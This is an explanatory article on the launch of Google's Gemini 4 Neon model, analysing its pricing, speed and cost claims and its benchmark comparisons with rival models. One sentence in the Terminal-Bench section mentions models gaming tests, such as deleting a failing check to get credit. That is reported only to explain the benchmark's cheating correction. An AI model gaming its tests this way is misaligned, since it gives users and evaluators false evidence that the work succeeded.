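# Gemini 4 Neon: its launch and Google's claim of near-Carbon performance at lower cost

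## What Google released and where it sits among the Gemini 4 models

Gemini 4 Neon is a large language model that Google released on 18 November 2026. It is the middle model of the Gemini 4 family, between the flagship, Gemini 4 Carbon, and the faster and cheaper Gemini 4 Hydrogen. Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google's chief AI architect and a senior vice president of its research division Google DeepMind, announced the release in *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* (2026), promising "frontier-level intelligence for complex coding and analysis at a lower cost". The industry uses "frontier" to describe the most capable models of the day.

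At release, Google claimed that Gemini 4 Neon performs nearly as well as Carbon, and is faster and cheaper. Impress Watch's *「Gemini 4 Neon」公開 Carbonに次ぐ性能で他社最上位に迫る新モデル* (2026) described Neon as next after Carbon in performance and close to other companies' best models. According to Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model*, Google says Neon finishes a task at about three times Carbon's speed and about 60% of its cost. Both figures are for whole tasks, which may take a model many steps.

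### How a model works through a task

A language model reads and writes in tokens, pieces of text that are often shorter than a word. Google charges by the token, and its rate is higher for output than for input. Neon costs $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. Before it answers, a model like Neon writes out reasoning in thinking tokens, which Google bills as output.

A model by itself cannot open a file or run a program. For that it needs a harness: software that offers the model a set of tools, carries out the tool calls that the model writes, and sends back the results. Suppose a developer asks for a repair to a function that misreads dates, because one of the project's automatic tests fails. The harness sends the model its standing instructions, a description of the tools and the developer's request. The model reasons for a while and asks to see the file. The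 harness fetches it and calls the model again, this time with everything from the first call plus the file. The model then asks the harness to change one line and rerun the test, and after a third call it reports that the test passes. With invented but plausible numbers, and supposing that the harness leaves old reasoning out of later calls, the count looks like this:

| Call to the model | Tokens going in | Of these, sent before | Thinking tokens out | Other tokens out |
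|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. It asks for the file | 6,000 | 0 | 900 | 100 |
| 2. It asks for the change and a new test run | 9,000 | 6,000 | 800 | 200 |
| 3. It reports the result | 10,000 | 9,000 | 300 | 200 |
| Total | 25,000 | 15,000 | 2,000 | 500 |

The developer reads a 200-token reply but pays for 27,500 tokens. Most of the input is repeated, because each call includes the history of the earlier ones. Providers therefore store input they have already processed and charge less for it when it is sent again. This is called cached input. Neon does this automatically when requests begin with the same 4,096 or more tokens, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026), so the 15,000 repeated tokens in the example could qualify for the lower rate. Most of the output is thinking, so two models with the same token prices can produce very different bills if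 one reasons at greater length.

The context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can take into account at once. The date repair fills about 10,000 tokens of it by its last call. A job with hundreds of tool calls on a large codebase can fill far more.

Google's thinking level setting gives users some control over how much a model reasons internally. Google Cloud's *Gemini 3 Flash*, the documentation for an earlier model, describes the setting as a way to balance response quality against delay and cost. At a low level, the model in the example might skip most of its 2,000 thinking tokens and still get the repair right, or it might change the wrong line and need three more calls, so a lower level does not always make a task cheaper. Neon could also achieve near-Carbon quality at one level and lower cost at another, so a figure for either is hard to interpret without knowing the level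 used.

Similarly, output speed, the number of tokens a model generates per second, applies only while the model is writing. The time per task also includes the harness's work, such as fetching the file and running the test, and grows with every additional call. The choice of harness also affects cost, because a harness that sends whole files costs more to run than one that sends extracts to the same model.

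### Four models in seven weeks

Neon was the fourth Gemini 4 model. The first was Argon, which Google announced on 30 September, according to *‘3x the speed and 60% of the cost’* (Constantin, 2026). *Gemini app rolling out Gemini 4 Argon* (Li, 2026) also gives the end of September, while Free Press Journal, an Indian newspaper, gives 1 October, perhaps only because of the time difference. Argon became generally available to customers, as a finished product rather than a preview, on 13 October, when Google (2026) described it to developers as "our most capable model".

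Argon held that position for exactly four weeks, until Google released Carbon on 10 November. Google Cloud had introduced Argon as a frontier model for complex, real-world tasks in coding, finance, law, cybersecurity and science. The November entry for Carbon lists the same fields in the same order, which shows how directly Carbon took Argon's place. Hydrogen followed on 12 November and Neon on 18 November.

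| Model | Generally available | Role that Google gives it | Thinking levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argon | 13 October (announced around 30 September) | Most capable model until Carbon arrived | low, medium, high |
| Carbon | 10 November | The hardest, longest projects | low, medium, high |
| Hydrogen | 12 November | Fast everyday work | low, medium, high, xhigh |
| Neon | 18 November | Demanding work that recurs often | low, medium, high, xhigh |

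Kavukcuoglu, quoted by Constantin, says Neon is for "complex, high-frequency workflows". A company that checks a thousand contracts a week has this kind of work. Each contract needs careful reading, so a fast, light model may miss things, but the company pays for a thousand readings a week, so the price of each one matters. For a single difficult project that runs for days, saving a third on the bill may matter less than getting a slightly better result. Google's division of work between the models makes sense only if Neon comes close to Carbon on hard tasks, since otherwise it would offer little over Hydrogen, which costs less.

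All four models can handle up to 1,048,576 tokens, but their thinking levels differ. Neon has an xhigh level, while Carbon stops at high. This affects later comparisons, because testing both models at their top settings compares Neon's xhigh with Carbon's high, and testing both at high runs Neon below its top setting.

### What Neon replaced

Fischer's *Google lança Gemini 4 Neon para substituir Argon; veja o que muda* (2026) reports that Neon replaces Argon and Gemini 3.1 Pro, a model from the previous generation, for subscribers in the Gemini app, Google's chatbot for the general public. Free Press Journal reports the same replacements without naming the products affected, and Constantin also places Argon's replacement in the app. Argon had been there for only five weeks, since Google opened it to subscribers on 13 October (*Gemini 4 Argon comes to the Gemini app*, 2026). Google tidied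 the app's list of models at the same time. Spider's Web's *Menu w Gemini to był chaos. Google posprzątał i dorzucił mocną nowość* (2026) described the old list as chaotic.

Neon replaces Argon for app subscribers, but Carbon replaces it for developers who use the Gemini API, the interface through which their programs send requests to Google's models. Google announced on 1 December that from 15 December all API requests for Argon will go to Carbon, at Carbon's rates, according to Releasebot's collection of its notices, *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* (2026). Argon and Carbon have the same request format, rate limits and standard prices, so existing programs will keep working. But Google warned that Carbon can use more thinking tokens on complex tasks, which raises the bill and the waiting time, and it suggested Neon for developers who want faster responses and fewer tokens per turn.

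There is less evidence of what happened to Gemini 3.1 Pro outside the app. Two days before Neon's release, Google Cloud still listed a preview version of Gemini 3.1 Pro among the models that business customers could run at a discount during off-peak hours. The API notices from Neon's launch to 3 December contain no instruction for Gemini 3.1 Pro users to move to Neon. It is also unclear what happened in AI Mode, the conversational form of Google Search. Southern (2026) reported in *Google Adds Gemini 4 Argon To AI Mode* that Google had added Argon there for paying subscribers in October, but Free Press Journal's list of the products that received Neon does not include AI Mode.

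### Neon's specifications

Neon's four thinking levels are low, medium, high and xhigh. High is the default, and Google recommends xhigh for deep reasoning. Users cannot set thinking below low. Requesting the "minimal" level that some earlier Gemini models offered produces an error, as does setting a fixed budget of thinking tokens.

Neon accepts text, images, audio, video and PDF files, according to *Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) by TrustList, a software directory that drew on Google's list of models. Google Cloud's notes also list Microsoft Office and OpenDocument files. On the day it released Neon, Google also began letting API users select parts of a file, such as a range of pages, one sheet of a workbook or a few minutes of a recording. The model processes only the selection, and the customer pays only for that. Neon can call outside programs, run code, operate a computer through its screen,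 and look things up with Google Search and Google Maps. TrustList found no statement from Google about the model's knowledge cutoff date.

Neon can generate up to 65,536 tokens (64K) at a time, according to Google Cloud's release notes. When it reaches that limit, a developer's program can ask it to continue, and can repeat this until input and output together reach 1,048,576 tokens (1M). A customer who sends in 300,000 tokens of documents therefore has room for 748,576 tokens of output, in at least twelve segments. Google's list gives both 64K and 1M as output limits without explaining the difference, and TrustList recorded neither.

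Thinking tokens and tool calls count toward these limits along with the final answer. Long reasoning therefore leaves less room for the reply in the same segment, and if a developer raises the thinking level without allowing for continuation, the answer may break off early. Input and output also share the million-token window.

### Neon as planner, Hydrogen as workforce

Google designed Neon for long jobs with many tool calls, which can be split among several models. Free Press Journal reports that in Antigravity, Google's coding platform, Neon can act as an orchestrator, directing several Hydrogen subagents at once. An agent is a model that works toward a goal through repeated tool calls, and a subagent is an agent that takes instructions from another agent.

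If the misread dates appeared in forty files instead of one, an orchestrator could plan the repair, give each subagent a few files, and check the results. Planning takes judgment, and planning mistakes spread to every file, which is a reason to give it to the stronger model. The edits are routine and can run in parallel. Hydrogen suits them because it is fast and cheap. Google had already made it the default for the Antigravity agent in Gemini Managed Agents, a service for developers. Antigravity also has a command that starts a team of agents that coordinate through a shared message board (Releasebot, *Gemini Enterprise Updates & Release Notes*, 2026).

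This arrangement complicates any comparison with Carbon. The bill for the forty files covers both Neon and Hydrogen, and the job may finish early because many subagents worked at once, regardless of Neon's own speed. Large savings in Antigravity therefore reflect the two models together, and a test of Neon alone might not reproduce them.

### Who can use it

Neon is for paying customers. Developers can use it through the paid tier of the Gemini API, for instance in Google AI Studio, a website for trying out models and building with them. Unlike Hydrogen, Neon has no free tier. Subscribers to Google's AI Pro and AI Ultra consumer plans can choose Neon in the Gemini app and in Antigravity. *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon for Faster Coding and Analysis* (Levytam, 2026) reported the rollout to both plans on the day of the release. Google suggests that app users try Neon for jobs such as analyzing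 billing statements and cross-checking receipts. Spider's Web expects them to notice faster work on documents and usage limits that last longer.

Businesses that build their own software can call Neon on Google's Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, with a choice between worldwide service and processing in the United States or the European Union. Gemini Enterprise, Google's ready-made assistant for companies, also received the model on 18 November, but Neon is off in the web and mobile apps until an administrator turns it on. In the developer tools, including Antigravity, Neon is on by default for licensed users unless their company keeps its own list of approved models. Google treated Carbon and Hydrogen the same way, so these settings don't reflect special caution about Neon. On 23 November, Google released a separate version for cybersecurity work, available only to approved defenders.

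### The rival models

Neon is often compared with four models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Google has sold access to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 since 22 September through Model Garden, its cloud catalog of models, and added Anthropic's newer Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol together. The independent testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Fable and Astra ahead of Neon overall. Google's own benchmarks compare Neon with Opus and Sol, so good results there would not show that Neon beats Fable or Astra.

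## Google's claims about speed and cost, and where they come from

News reports of Neon's release gave two figures for its cost relative to Carbon. One was 60% of Carbon's cost, reported alongside a speed three times Carbon's. The other was a cost per task 32% lower than Carbon's. Google also claimed savings over other companies' models, at two thinking levels.

| Claim | Who made it | Neon's thinking level | Compared with | Neon's cost for every $1.00 spent on the other model |
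|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three times the speed at 60% of the cost | Probably Glean, a customer | Unknown | Carbon | $0.60 |
| 32% lower cost per task | Google | high | Carbon | $0.68 |
| About 50% to 80% lower cost per task | Google | high | Rivals' frontier models | $0.20 to $0.50 |
| At least 36% lower cost per task | Google | xhigh | Rivals' top settings | $0.64 or less |

### Where "three times faster" comes from

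English-language reports attribute the claim of threefold speed to Google. Free Press Journal writes that Neon finishes tasks "about three times faster than Carbon" at roughly 60% of the cost. AlternativeTo's *Google launches Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) uses nearly the same wording but specifies that the cost is "per task". Constantin put "3x the speed and 60% of the cost" in quotation marks in the headline, which suggests that somebody had used those exact words.

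That was probably Glean, an American company that sells workplace search software. The attribution comes from 凤凰网's *奇袭GPT-6.2！谷歌迄今最强Gemini登场，7周内第四发，RSI时代真来了* (2026), a report that the Chinese technology outlet Zhidx compiled from Google's material and posts on X. In an early evaluation, Glean found that Neon matched or exceeded Carbon's overall quality at three times the speed and 60% of the cost. Glean thought this balance suited multi-step work that needs accuracy, detail and quick responses.

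Google most likely published Glean's finding as a customer comment in its launch material, and reporters shortened this to "Google says". Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, may have repeated it too, since Free Press Journal links to a post of his on X. But neither Free Press Journal nor AlternativeTo names a Google test that produced these two numbers. In the sentence Constantin quotes, Kavukcuoglu says only that Neon works "faster and more cost efficiently".

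The difference matters because Google can see how its models perform for all its customers, while Glean can see only its own workload. Glean had not posted about Neon on its blog by 3 December, although that day it announced that another new model, Grok 4.7, was available in its products. The blog gives an idea of what Glean's software does. An engineer investigating an outage, for example, needs information from the company wiki, chat system, ticketing system and code repository. A model helping with this would read a lot of text and might write only a short answer, so its cost would depend heavily on input. Its speed would depend partly on how quickly the searches run.

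The harness would also affect the results. In July, Glean described a harness for its coding agent that cut token use by 24% on business workflows. If such a design helps one model more than another, it changes the ratio between their costs, and a customer with a different harness may not see the same saving.

Glean has published much fuller comparisons of other models. Its *Right-sizing intelligence*, from August, draws on a benchmark of more than 180 business tasks and gives each model's thinking level, quality score and cost. Claude Opus 5 at high scored 67 at a cost of $2.96, and Gemini 3.7 Flash at high scored 61 at $0.47, so six more points cost about six times as much. Glean's statement about Neon and Carbon gives no scores, thinking levels or dollar amounts, so readers can't compare the two models this way.

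### Google's own cost figures

The 32% figure seems to come from Google. Free Press Journal and 凤凰网 both attribute it to the company and tie it to high, Neon's default level. 凤凰网 gives it in the same sentence as Neon's score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests. *Gemini 4 Neon是好车，奈何Antigravity跑不起来* (2026), from the Chinese business news site 虎嗅网, also lists it beside the index results, so the index was probably the basis for the comparison.

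However, the testing firm reported a bigger saving than Google did. According to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026), Neon at the high level matches Carbon at the same level and costs more than 50% less per task, based on Carbon's standard price. Google may have used Carbon's promotional price, which would make the saving smaller, or different runs or levels.

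Carbon's standard rates are twice its promotional rates. If Google calculated its 32% saving using the standard rates, a customer running the same tasks in launch week could have paid more for Neon than for Carbon.

It is also unclear whether Neon saves money by using fewer tokens. Free Press Journal says Google's cost claims depend on Neon using fewer tokens, and Google recommended Neon in its December notice to developers who want fewer tokens per turn. Google also reports that Neon needed about half as many tokens as Carbon on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can confirm that software flaws are exploitable. But Artificial Analysis found that Neon at xhigh used about 15% more output tokens per task than Carbon on the Artificial Analysis index, and that the whole saving came from lower token prices. These results can all be true, since they come from different tasks and settings.

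Google's comparisons with rivals are less specific. 凤凰网 reports that, at its high setting, Neon costs about 50% to 80% less per task than competing frontier models. The figure appears alongside two rankings: the Vals Index, which covers business knowledge work, and Agent Arena, which draws on people's sessions with agents. Google says Neon is on the Pareto frontier of both, meaning that no other model listed there is both better and cheaper. A cheap model with poor results can also be on the frontier, so a place on it doesn't by itself show that Neon performs well.

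The claimed saving for Neon at xhigh is at least 36% compared with rivals at their highest settings. An AI-generated article on Sina Finance, which cites a note from the brokerage Southwest Securities, also calls this figure official. This comparison is more demanding than the one behind the 50% to 80% range, because all the models run at full effort. That range may partly reflect Neon running below its top level while its rivals ran at theirs.

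### Why 60% of the cost is not 32% less

A 32% reduction leaves 68% of the original cost. Work that costs $1,000 with Carbon would cost $680 with Neon by Google's figure and $600 by Glean's. The gap between 68% and 60% is too large to be explained by rounding.

Carbon's two prices don't explain it by themselves either. If Google and Glean had identical results and only Glean used the standard price, Carbon's bill would be up to twice as high in Glean's calculation. Google's ratio of 0.68 would then become as low as 0.34, well below 0.60. Price could still have contributed if the tasks or thinking levels also differed.

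A difference in thinking levels could explain the gap without a difference in price. In Artificial Analysis's tests, Neon cost about 17% less than Carbon when Neon was set to xhigh, and more than 50% less when it was set to high. Carbon was set to high and charged at its standard price in both comparisons. Changing Neon's level therefore moved the cost ratio from about 0.83 to below 0.50, a range that includes both 0.60 and 0.68. Different tasks could have had a similar effect. Google's figure probably comes from a public index and Glean's from business work, so the tasks almost certainly differed, but there is no way to tell how much of the gap this explains.

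### Three meanings of "faster"

Neon's speed lead over Carbon differs across output speed, time to the first token and time per task.

Artificial Analysis measured output speeds of about 110 tokens per second for Neon and 57 for Carbon, making Neon 1.9 times as fast. O'Shei (2026), in *Gemini 4 Neon shows how speed skews arena scores*, cites a blogger's figures of 127 and 46 on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. Those figures make Neon almost 2.8 times as fast, the closest of these measurements to Glean's threefold figure.

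*Gemini 4 Neon Targets Carbon-Level Reasoning at Lower Cost* (Voss, 2026) reports that Neon's time to first token, the wait before any output arrives, is about 56.5 seconds at xhigh. Neon probably spends most of that time thinking. At 110 tokens per second, it could write about 6,200 thinking tokens before the visible answer begins. Lower thinking levels should shorten the wait.

In its general description of Neon, Google promises fast "end-to-end" completion of tasks, according to Impress Watch, so the claim is about time per task. Artificial Analysis measured about 21 minutes for Neon at xhigh and 36 for Carbon at high, making Neon about 1.7 times as fast.

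A model that writes three times as fast can still finish a job much less than three times as fast, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose Carbon writes 60,000 tokens during a job at 50 tokens per second, which takes 20 minutes, and searches and software tests take another 10 minutes. Neon writes at 150 tokens per second but produces 15% more tokens, or 69,000 in all.

| | Writing | Searches and software tests | Whole task |
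|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon | 20 min | 10 min | 30 min |
| Neon | 7 min 40 s | 10 min | 17 min 40 s |

Neon generates tokens three times as fast here but finishes the job only 1.7 times as fast, because the tools take as long with either model and the extra tokens use up some of the time saved. 虎嗅网 also warns that faster output doesn't speed up every task by the same factor.

Glean's word, as 凤凰网 reports it, was "speed". Free Press Journal and AlternativeTo interpreted this as faster completion of tasks. The Sina Finance article goes further and states that the threefold gain covers the whole job from start to finish. Its example is a contract summary that takes Carbon several minutes and Neon one or two, but it cites no measurement apart from Glean's. This interpretation may still be right. At the high setting, Neon should write fewer thinking tokens than at xhigh and so finish sooner, and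 a threefold gain per task is plausible for work that is mostly writing. It would be harder to reach on tasks where much of the time is spent waiting for searches.

### How Google ranks Neon against Carbon

Glean's claim that Neon equals or exceeds Carbon in quality is stronger than Google's position. Google still assigns its hardest and longest projects to Carbon. AlternativeTo writes that Carbon remains Google's most capable model overall, though the company says Neon outperforms it on some tasks. AiSeek's *Google introduces Gemini 4 Neon, ranked #3 overall at its xhigh level* (2026), an automated news summary, also reports that Google calls Carbon the more powerful model. 虎嗅网 concludes that Neon does not fully replace Carbon.

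Google also advertises Neon's score of 61 on the Artificial Analysis index, one point above Carbon's. According to 凤凰网, Google reports that Neon writes more secure code than Carbon at all three difficulty levels of the AutoBaxBench test.

Google can rank Carbon above Neon without contradicting these scores. An index averages many tests, so Carbon could be better at projects that run for days but score a point lower on shorter tasks. Neon leads by one point at xhigh, but the 32% saving applies at high.

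### What Glean's statement can show

Glean's result is some evidence that Neon can be much faster and cheaper than Carbon without a loss of quality. Glean has reason to measure this carefully, because it pays for models and offers its customers several. It also works with Google's competitors, including OpenAI and Anthropic, so it has no obvious need to flatter Google. But if Google chose the comment for its launch, it had little reason to pick a customer who saw no improvement.

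Readers also can't infer much about a typical task from the 60% figure without knowing the number of tasks and the cost of each. Suppose Glean tried ten tasks. Carbon cost $1 on each of nine tasks and $11 on the tenth, where it got stuck rereading files, for a total of $20. Neon cost $1.20 on every task, for a total of $12. Neon's total would be 60% of Carbon's, even though Neon cost more on nine of the ten tasks. A customer whose work never sends Carbon into such a loop would pay 20% more by switching to Neon.

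## Google's benchmark comparison with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.2 Sol

Google compared Neon with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.2 Sol on 18 benchmarks, and Neon scored highest on 15, according to *まさかのOpus5.5超え！Googleの新中位AI「Gemini 4 Neon」発表！* (2026), an article from the Japanese smartphone news site すまほん!!. Deccan Chronicle's *Google Introduces New Gemini 4 Neon AI Model* (2026), an agency report, says only that Neon wins "in most listed tests". Neon lost to Opus on two coding tests, Terminal-Bench 4.1 and FrontierCode 2.0, and to Sol on Chartography, a test of reading charts. The 15 may include shared first places, but none of the scores below are tied.

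| Test | Neon | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.2 Sol | Neon's thinking level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5.0.1 | 61 | 59 | 57 | xhigh |
| Vals Index v2.2 | 70.9% | 70.1% | 66.1% | Unstated |
| CursorBench 4.1 | 65.4% | 58.1% | No score | Unstated |
| Terminal-Bench 4.1 | 65.2% | 65.8% | 61.5% | high |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 46.2% | Above Neon | Not above Neon | high |
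| Chartography | Below Sol | Not above Neon | Highest | Unstated |
| GraphWalks, 256K to 1M tokens | 95.2% | 66.8% | 80.1% | Unstated |

The GraphWalks scores come from 凤凰网's *刚刚，Gemini 4 Neon 突袭发布，性价比一夜斩杀 Opus 5.5* (2026), which calls Opus's lead on the two coding tests slight. AiSeek's summary of Google's announcement gives the FrontierCode score and three science results for Neon: RiemannBench (84.0%), HLE-Diamond (71.3%) and Terminal-Bench Science (70.5%).

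Neon's thinking level varies from row to row. It scored 61 on the Intelligence Index at xhigh, but ran at high on the two coding tests where it trails Opus. Opus leads by only 0.6 points on Terminal-Bench, so Neon might have won there at xhigh. The CursorBench row has no score for Sol, so Neon beat only one rival on that test.

### What the tests measure

Terminal-Bench tests how well a model does practical coding jobs by typing commands into a terminal, according to R&D World's *Agentic coding benchmark* (2026), which describes an earlier version of the test. すまほん!! labels the scores in Google's table as success rates corrected for cheating, which presumably means that a model gets no credit for tricks such as deleting a check that its program fails.

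Cognition, a coding company, launched FrontierCode 2.0 in October (*FrontierCode 2.0*, 2026). It uses a stricter standard, grading a model's changes to a project on whether the project's maintainer would accept them. A maintainer can reject working code, for example because it duplicates something the project already has or because nobody else will be able to follow it.

Neon's biggest known lead is on GraphWalks, where it is 15.1 points ahead of Sol and 28.4 ahead of Opus. Google DeepMind says in its comparison table for Carbon that the test involves breadth-first search through 256,000 to a million tokens. A comparable task would be to read a list of direct flights as long as several novels and name the airports exactly two flights from Oslo. The model would have to find every flight out of Oslo, then every flight out of the airports they reach. The score, called F1, falls when the model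 leaves out correct airports or adds wrong ones. If there are ten correct airports and the model lists eight of them plus two wrong ones, it scores 80%.

Google DeepMind lists RiemannBench and Terminal-Bench Science under science and mathematics. HLE-Diamond appears to be a selection from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions.

### SWE-sweep and the effect of the harness

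SWE-sweep is a test of agentic coding. AiSeek reports that Neon succeeded on 12.8% of the tasks with the mini-SWE harness and 39.0% with the Antigravity harness.

The mini-SWE harness is deliberately simple, and the model does nearly everything through terminal commands. If the misread dates from the earlier example came from somewhere in a project with thousands of files, the model would have to search for the right files itself, keep track of what it had tried, and remember to rerun the tests. A fuller harness can provide a search tool, keep a list of unfinished steps, and send back test results after every change, so the model has fewer chances to go wrong.

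Antigravity also lets Neon give work to Hydrogen subagents. If Google used them in this test, the 39.0% is a combined score for Neon and Hydrogen. Subagents can raise scores. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 88.8 alone and 91.9 in a mode with subagents, according to R&D World's chart. Subagents also make each attempt more expensive. The cost per solved task would be higher in Antigravity than in the mini-SWE harness only if each attempt cost more than about three times as much.

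Harness effects have been much smaller in outside tests. On Scale Labs' *SWE Atlas*, where models answer questions about large codebases, GPT 5.4 scored 36.3 in a mini-SWE harness and 40.8 in OpenAI's Codex. Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 30 to 33.3 when run in Anthropic's Claude Code. Both gains are a little over a tenth of the original score, whereas Neon's score tripled. A good harness may help more on SWE-sweep than on a question-and-answer test, or Google may have fitted Antigravity unusually well to this kind of work.

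Neon scored 39.0% on SWE-sweep in Antigravity and 12.8% in mini-SWE, a simpler harness. Only the 12.8% is comparable to a rival's score from a simple harness. Google DeepMind's table for Carbon lists SWE-sweep scores of 9.6% for Carbon and 3.6% for Opus 5.5. It names no harness, but these scores are much closer to Neon's 12.8% than to its 39.0%, so they probably come from a simple one. Neon's Antigravity score is almost eleven times Opus's score, and its mini-SWE score is about three and a half times Opus's. Neon is well ahead either way, but two thirds of its Antigravity score comes from the harness. Opus might also score much higher in Claude Code.

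A shared harness makes comparisons of models fairer, but giving every model the same instructions leaves the quality of each company's harness unmeasured, and customers often buy the model and harness together. The software developer Simon Willison pointed out this drawback in another coding test, SWE-bench. For a subscriber who uses Neon in Antigravity, 39.0% is the more relevant score. For a company that calls Neon from its own software, 12.8% is the better starting point, and the company would need to test how much its own harness adds. *Gemini 4 Neon Review* (Aleinikov, 2026) also warns developers that Neon does far worse on coding in bare, text-only harnesses.

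### Which results come from outside Google

TrustList separates the outside rankings that Google cites from Google's own tests. The outside rankings include the Intelligence Index, the Vals Index and AutomationBench, an office-work test from the software company Zapier. Google's figures come from internal safety evaluations and work in Antigravity.

Some of the remaining rows probably also come from outside measurements. Google DeepMind credits the Terminal-Bench 4.0 and Terminal-Bench Science scores in its table for Carbon to Artificial Analysis. It gives no outside source for GraphWalks, RiemannBench or Chartography, so Google may have run those itself.

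The rows also seem to overlap. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) lists Terminal-Bench Science and HLE-Diamond among the nine tests in the Intelligence Index. Google probably also gave these two tests their own rows, so a good result on either one would have helped Neon both in that row and in the index. The 15 wins would then amount to fewer than 15 independent pieces of evidence.

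Vals AI, a testing company, produces the Vals Index. On its *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), the top three entries, from Anthropic, DeepSeek and OpenAI, were all run in the same harness, the mini-SWE agent. On the Vals Index, Neon beats Opus by 0.8 points and Sol by 4.8, but AiSeek reports that Google puts it second overall, so the leader must be a model that isn't in Google's comparison. The top scores on the index are also close together. Google DeepMind earlier listed Carbon at 70.4% and Opus at 70.2%, so Neon's 70.9% is a very small improvement.

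Google also says that Neon ranks first on Legal Research Bench and Tax Agent Bench. This suggests that an outside body publishes the rankings, but AiSeek's account doesn't name the organizer or give Neon's scores. Without the scores, it's hard to know whether a law firm or an accountant could rely on Neon, since the top-ranked model may still fail most of the time if the others do worse.

Another tax test is the tax part of Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, in which an agent investigates a client's records, looks for problems the client may have missed and prepares the tax work. An attempt passes if it meets 95% of the grading criteria. Claude Sonnet 5.5 has the best result, passing only 10.8% of attempts. Opus 5.5 passes 9.2% and Gemini 4 Argon 3.2%. If Neon is the best model for tax work, Google has improved a great deal on Argon in seven weeks. It's also possible that Tax Agent Bench covers narrower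 tasks that suit Google's models better.

### The missing flagships

Google's table omits GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, the two models that Artificial Analysis ranks above Neon. Google could have tested both, since its cloud service already offered Fable and OpenAI launched Astra together with Sol, the cheaper model that the table includes.

There is a reasonable case for leaving out much more expensive models. A company that wants to process a thousand contracts a week chooses among models it can afford, and scores from models outside its budget won't help it decide. Neon's token prices are 25% below those of Opus, according to Aleinikov, so the two are plausible alternatives. Google has also matched rivals to its own model in earlier comparisons. *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026), Google DeepMind's model card for a light, fast model, includes Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra in its comparison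 but no flagship from Anthropic or OpenAI. Google compared Carbon, its own flagship, with GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1.

Opus 5.5 was also a strong model to compare against. The table for Carbon has scores for both Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 on 13 tests, and Opus scored higher on all of them. It was Anthropic's best model on these tests until Fable 5.2 came out.

Price is a weaker reason for leaving Fable 5.2 out of the comparison when cost is measured per task. In Artificial Analysis's coding tests, a task cost $6.86 with Neon, $12.61 with Opus and $15.47 with Fable. Opus's cost is much closer to Fable's than to Neon's, so a comparison that included Opus could also have included Fable.

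Google also promised "frontier-level intelligence" in Kavukcuoglu's announcement, which invites a comparison with the best models available. Neon would lose at least two of its 15 first places in such a comparison. It drops from first to third on the Intelligence Index when Astra and Fable are included, and it is second overall on the Vals Index.

Neon trails Fable as well as Opus on FrontierCode 2.0. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports 49.1% for Fable, the best score in Anthropic's comparison and 2.9 points above Neon's. Google's figure is for Neon at the high setting, so xhigh might narrow the gap. The two companies may also have set up the test differently.

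Google's two tables share several tests, which makes it possible to put Neon beside the earlier flagships:

| Test | Neon | Carbon | GPT-6 Astra | Opus 5.5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraphWalks | 95.2% | 96.2% | 71.8% | 66.8% | 65.0% |
| RiemannBench | 84.0% | 72.0% | 72.0% | 69.6% | 65.6% |
| Terminal-Bench Science | 70.5% | 64.8% | 63.3% | 59.0% | 43.3% |
| SWE-sweep (Neon in mini-SWE) | 12.8% | 9.6% | 9.5% | 3.6% | 2.9% |

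Neon outscores both older flagships on all four tests. It also beats Carbon on three and comes within a point of it on GraphWalks. These results support Google's claim of near-Carbon performance, at least on these tests, if the test setups match. But the older models' scores don't reliably indicate how their successors would perform. GPT-6.2 Sol, the cheaper model of its generation, scored 80.1% on GraphWalks, 8.3 points above GPT-6 Astra, so GPT-6.2 Astra could well be stronger still.

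Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) tested Neon, GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 together in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*. The research firm SemiAnalysis built GDPx with help from 14 data suppliers. It has 206 tasks in 11 fields where SemiAnalysis expects the most capable models to matter most, including chip design, biology, law and quantitative trading. Astra came first. Kan and colleagues call Neon an impressive improvement for Google but "still overrated", and Fable smart but expensive. They also found Astra bad at software engineering, so adding it to Google's table might not have made Neon look much worse in the coding rows.

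### What a developer's table can establish

A table like Google's is good evidence of large differences. Only a serious flaw in the test could falsely produce a lead as large as Neon's 28 points over Opus on GraphWalks, and anyone with access to the models can repeat the measurement. One possible flaw is that the input is too long for a rival's context window. Google DeepMind's *Model Evaluation* (2026), a document from May about Gemini 3.5 Flash, noted that the million-token version of another long-context test did not fit into the context windows of competing models. If that still applied to Opus, part of the gap would come from the size of its window. The results where Neon loses are also credible, because Google had no reason to make Neon look worse.

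On a test with 100 tasks, Opus's 0.6-point lead on Terminal-Bench would be less than one task, and a second run could reverse it. RiemannBench is probably a small test, because its five scores in the table above and the 76.0% that Google DeepMind lists for Argon are all multiples of 0.8. Scores would follow that pattern if each model made 125 attempts, for instance by trying 25 problems five times each. In that case, Neon's 14.4-point lead over Opus amounts to 18 attempts, and four problems that Neon can solve and Opus can't would be enough to explain it.

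Developers also tend to report lower scores for a rival than the rival does. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, R&D World's chart lists OpenAI's figure for Claude Opus 4.8 as 78.9, while Anthropic's own testing gave 82.7. For Claude Mythos 5, the figures are 84.3 and 88.0. A company knows best which harness and settings suit its own model, so these gaps don't require dishonesty. But a shift of nearly four points would be enough to reverse Neon's leads over Opus on the Intelligence Index and the Vals Index if Google had measured those itself, which is a good reason to give more weight to results measured by outside organizations.

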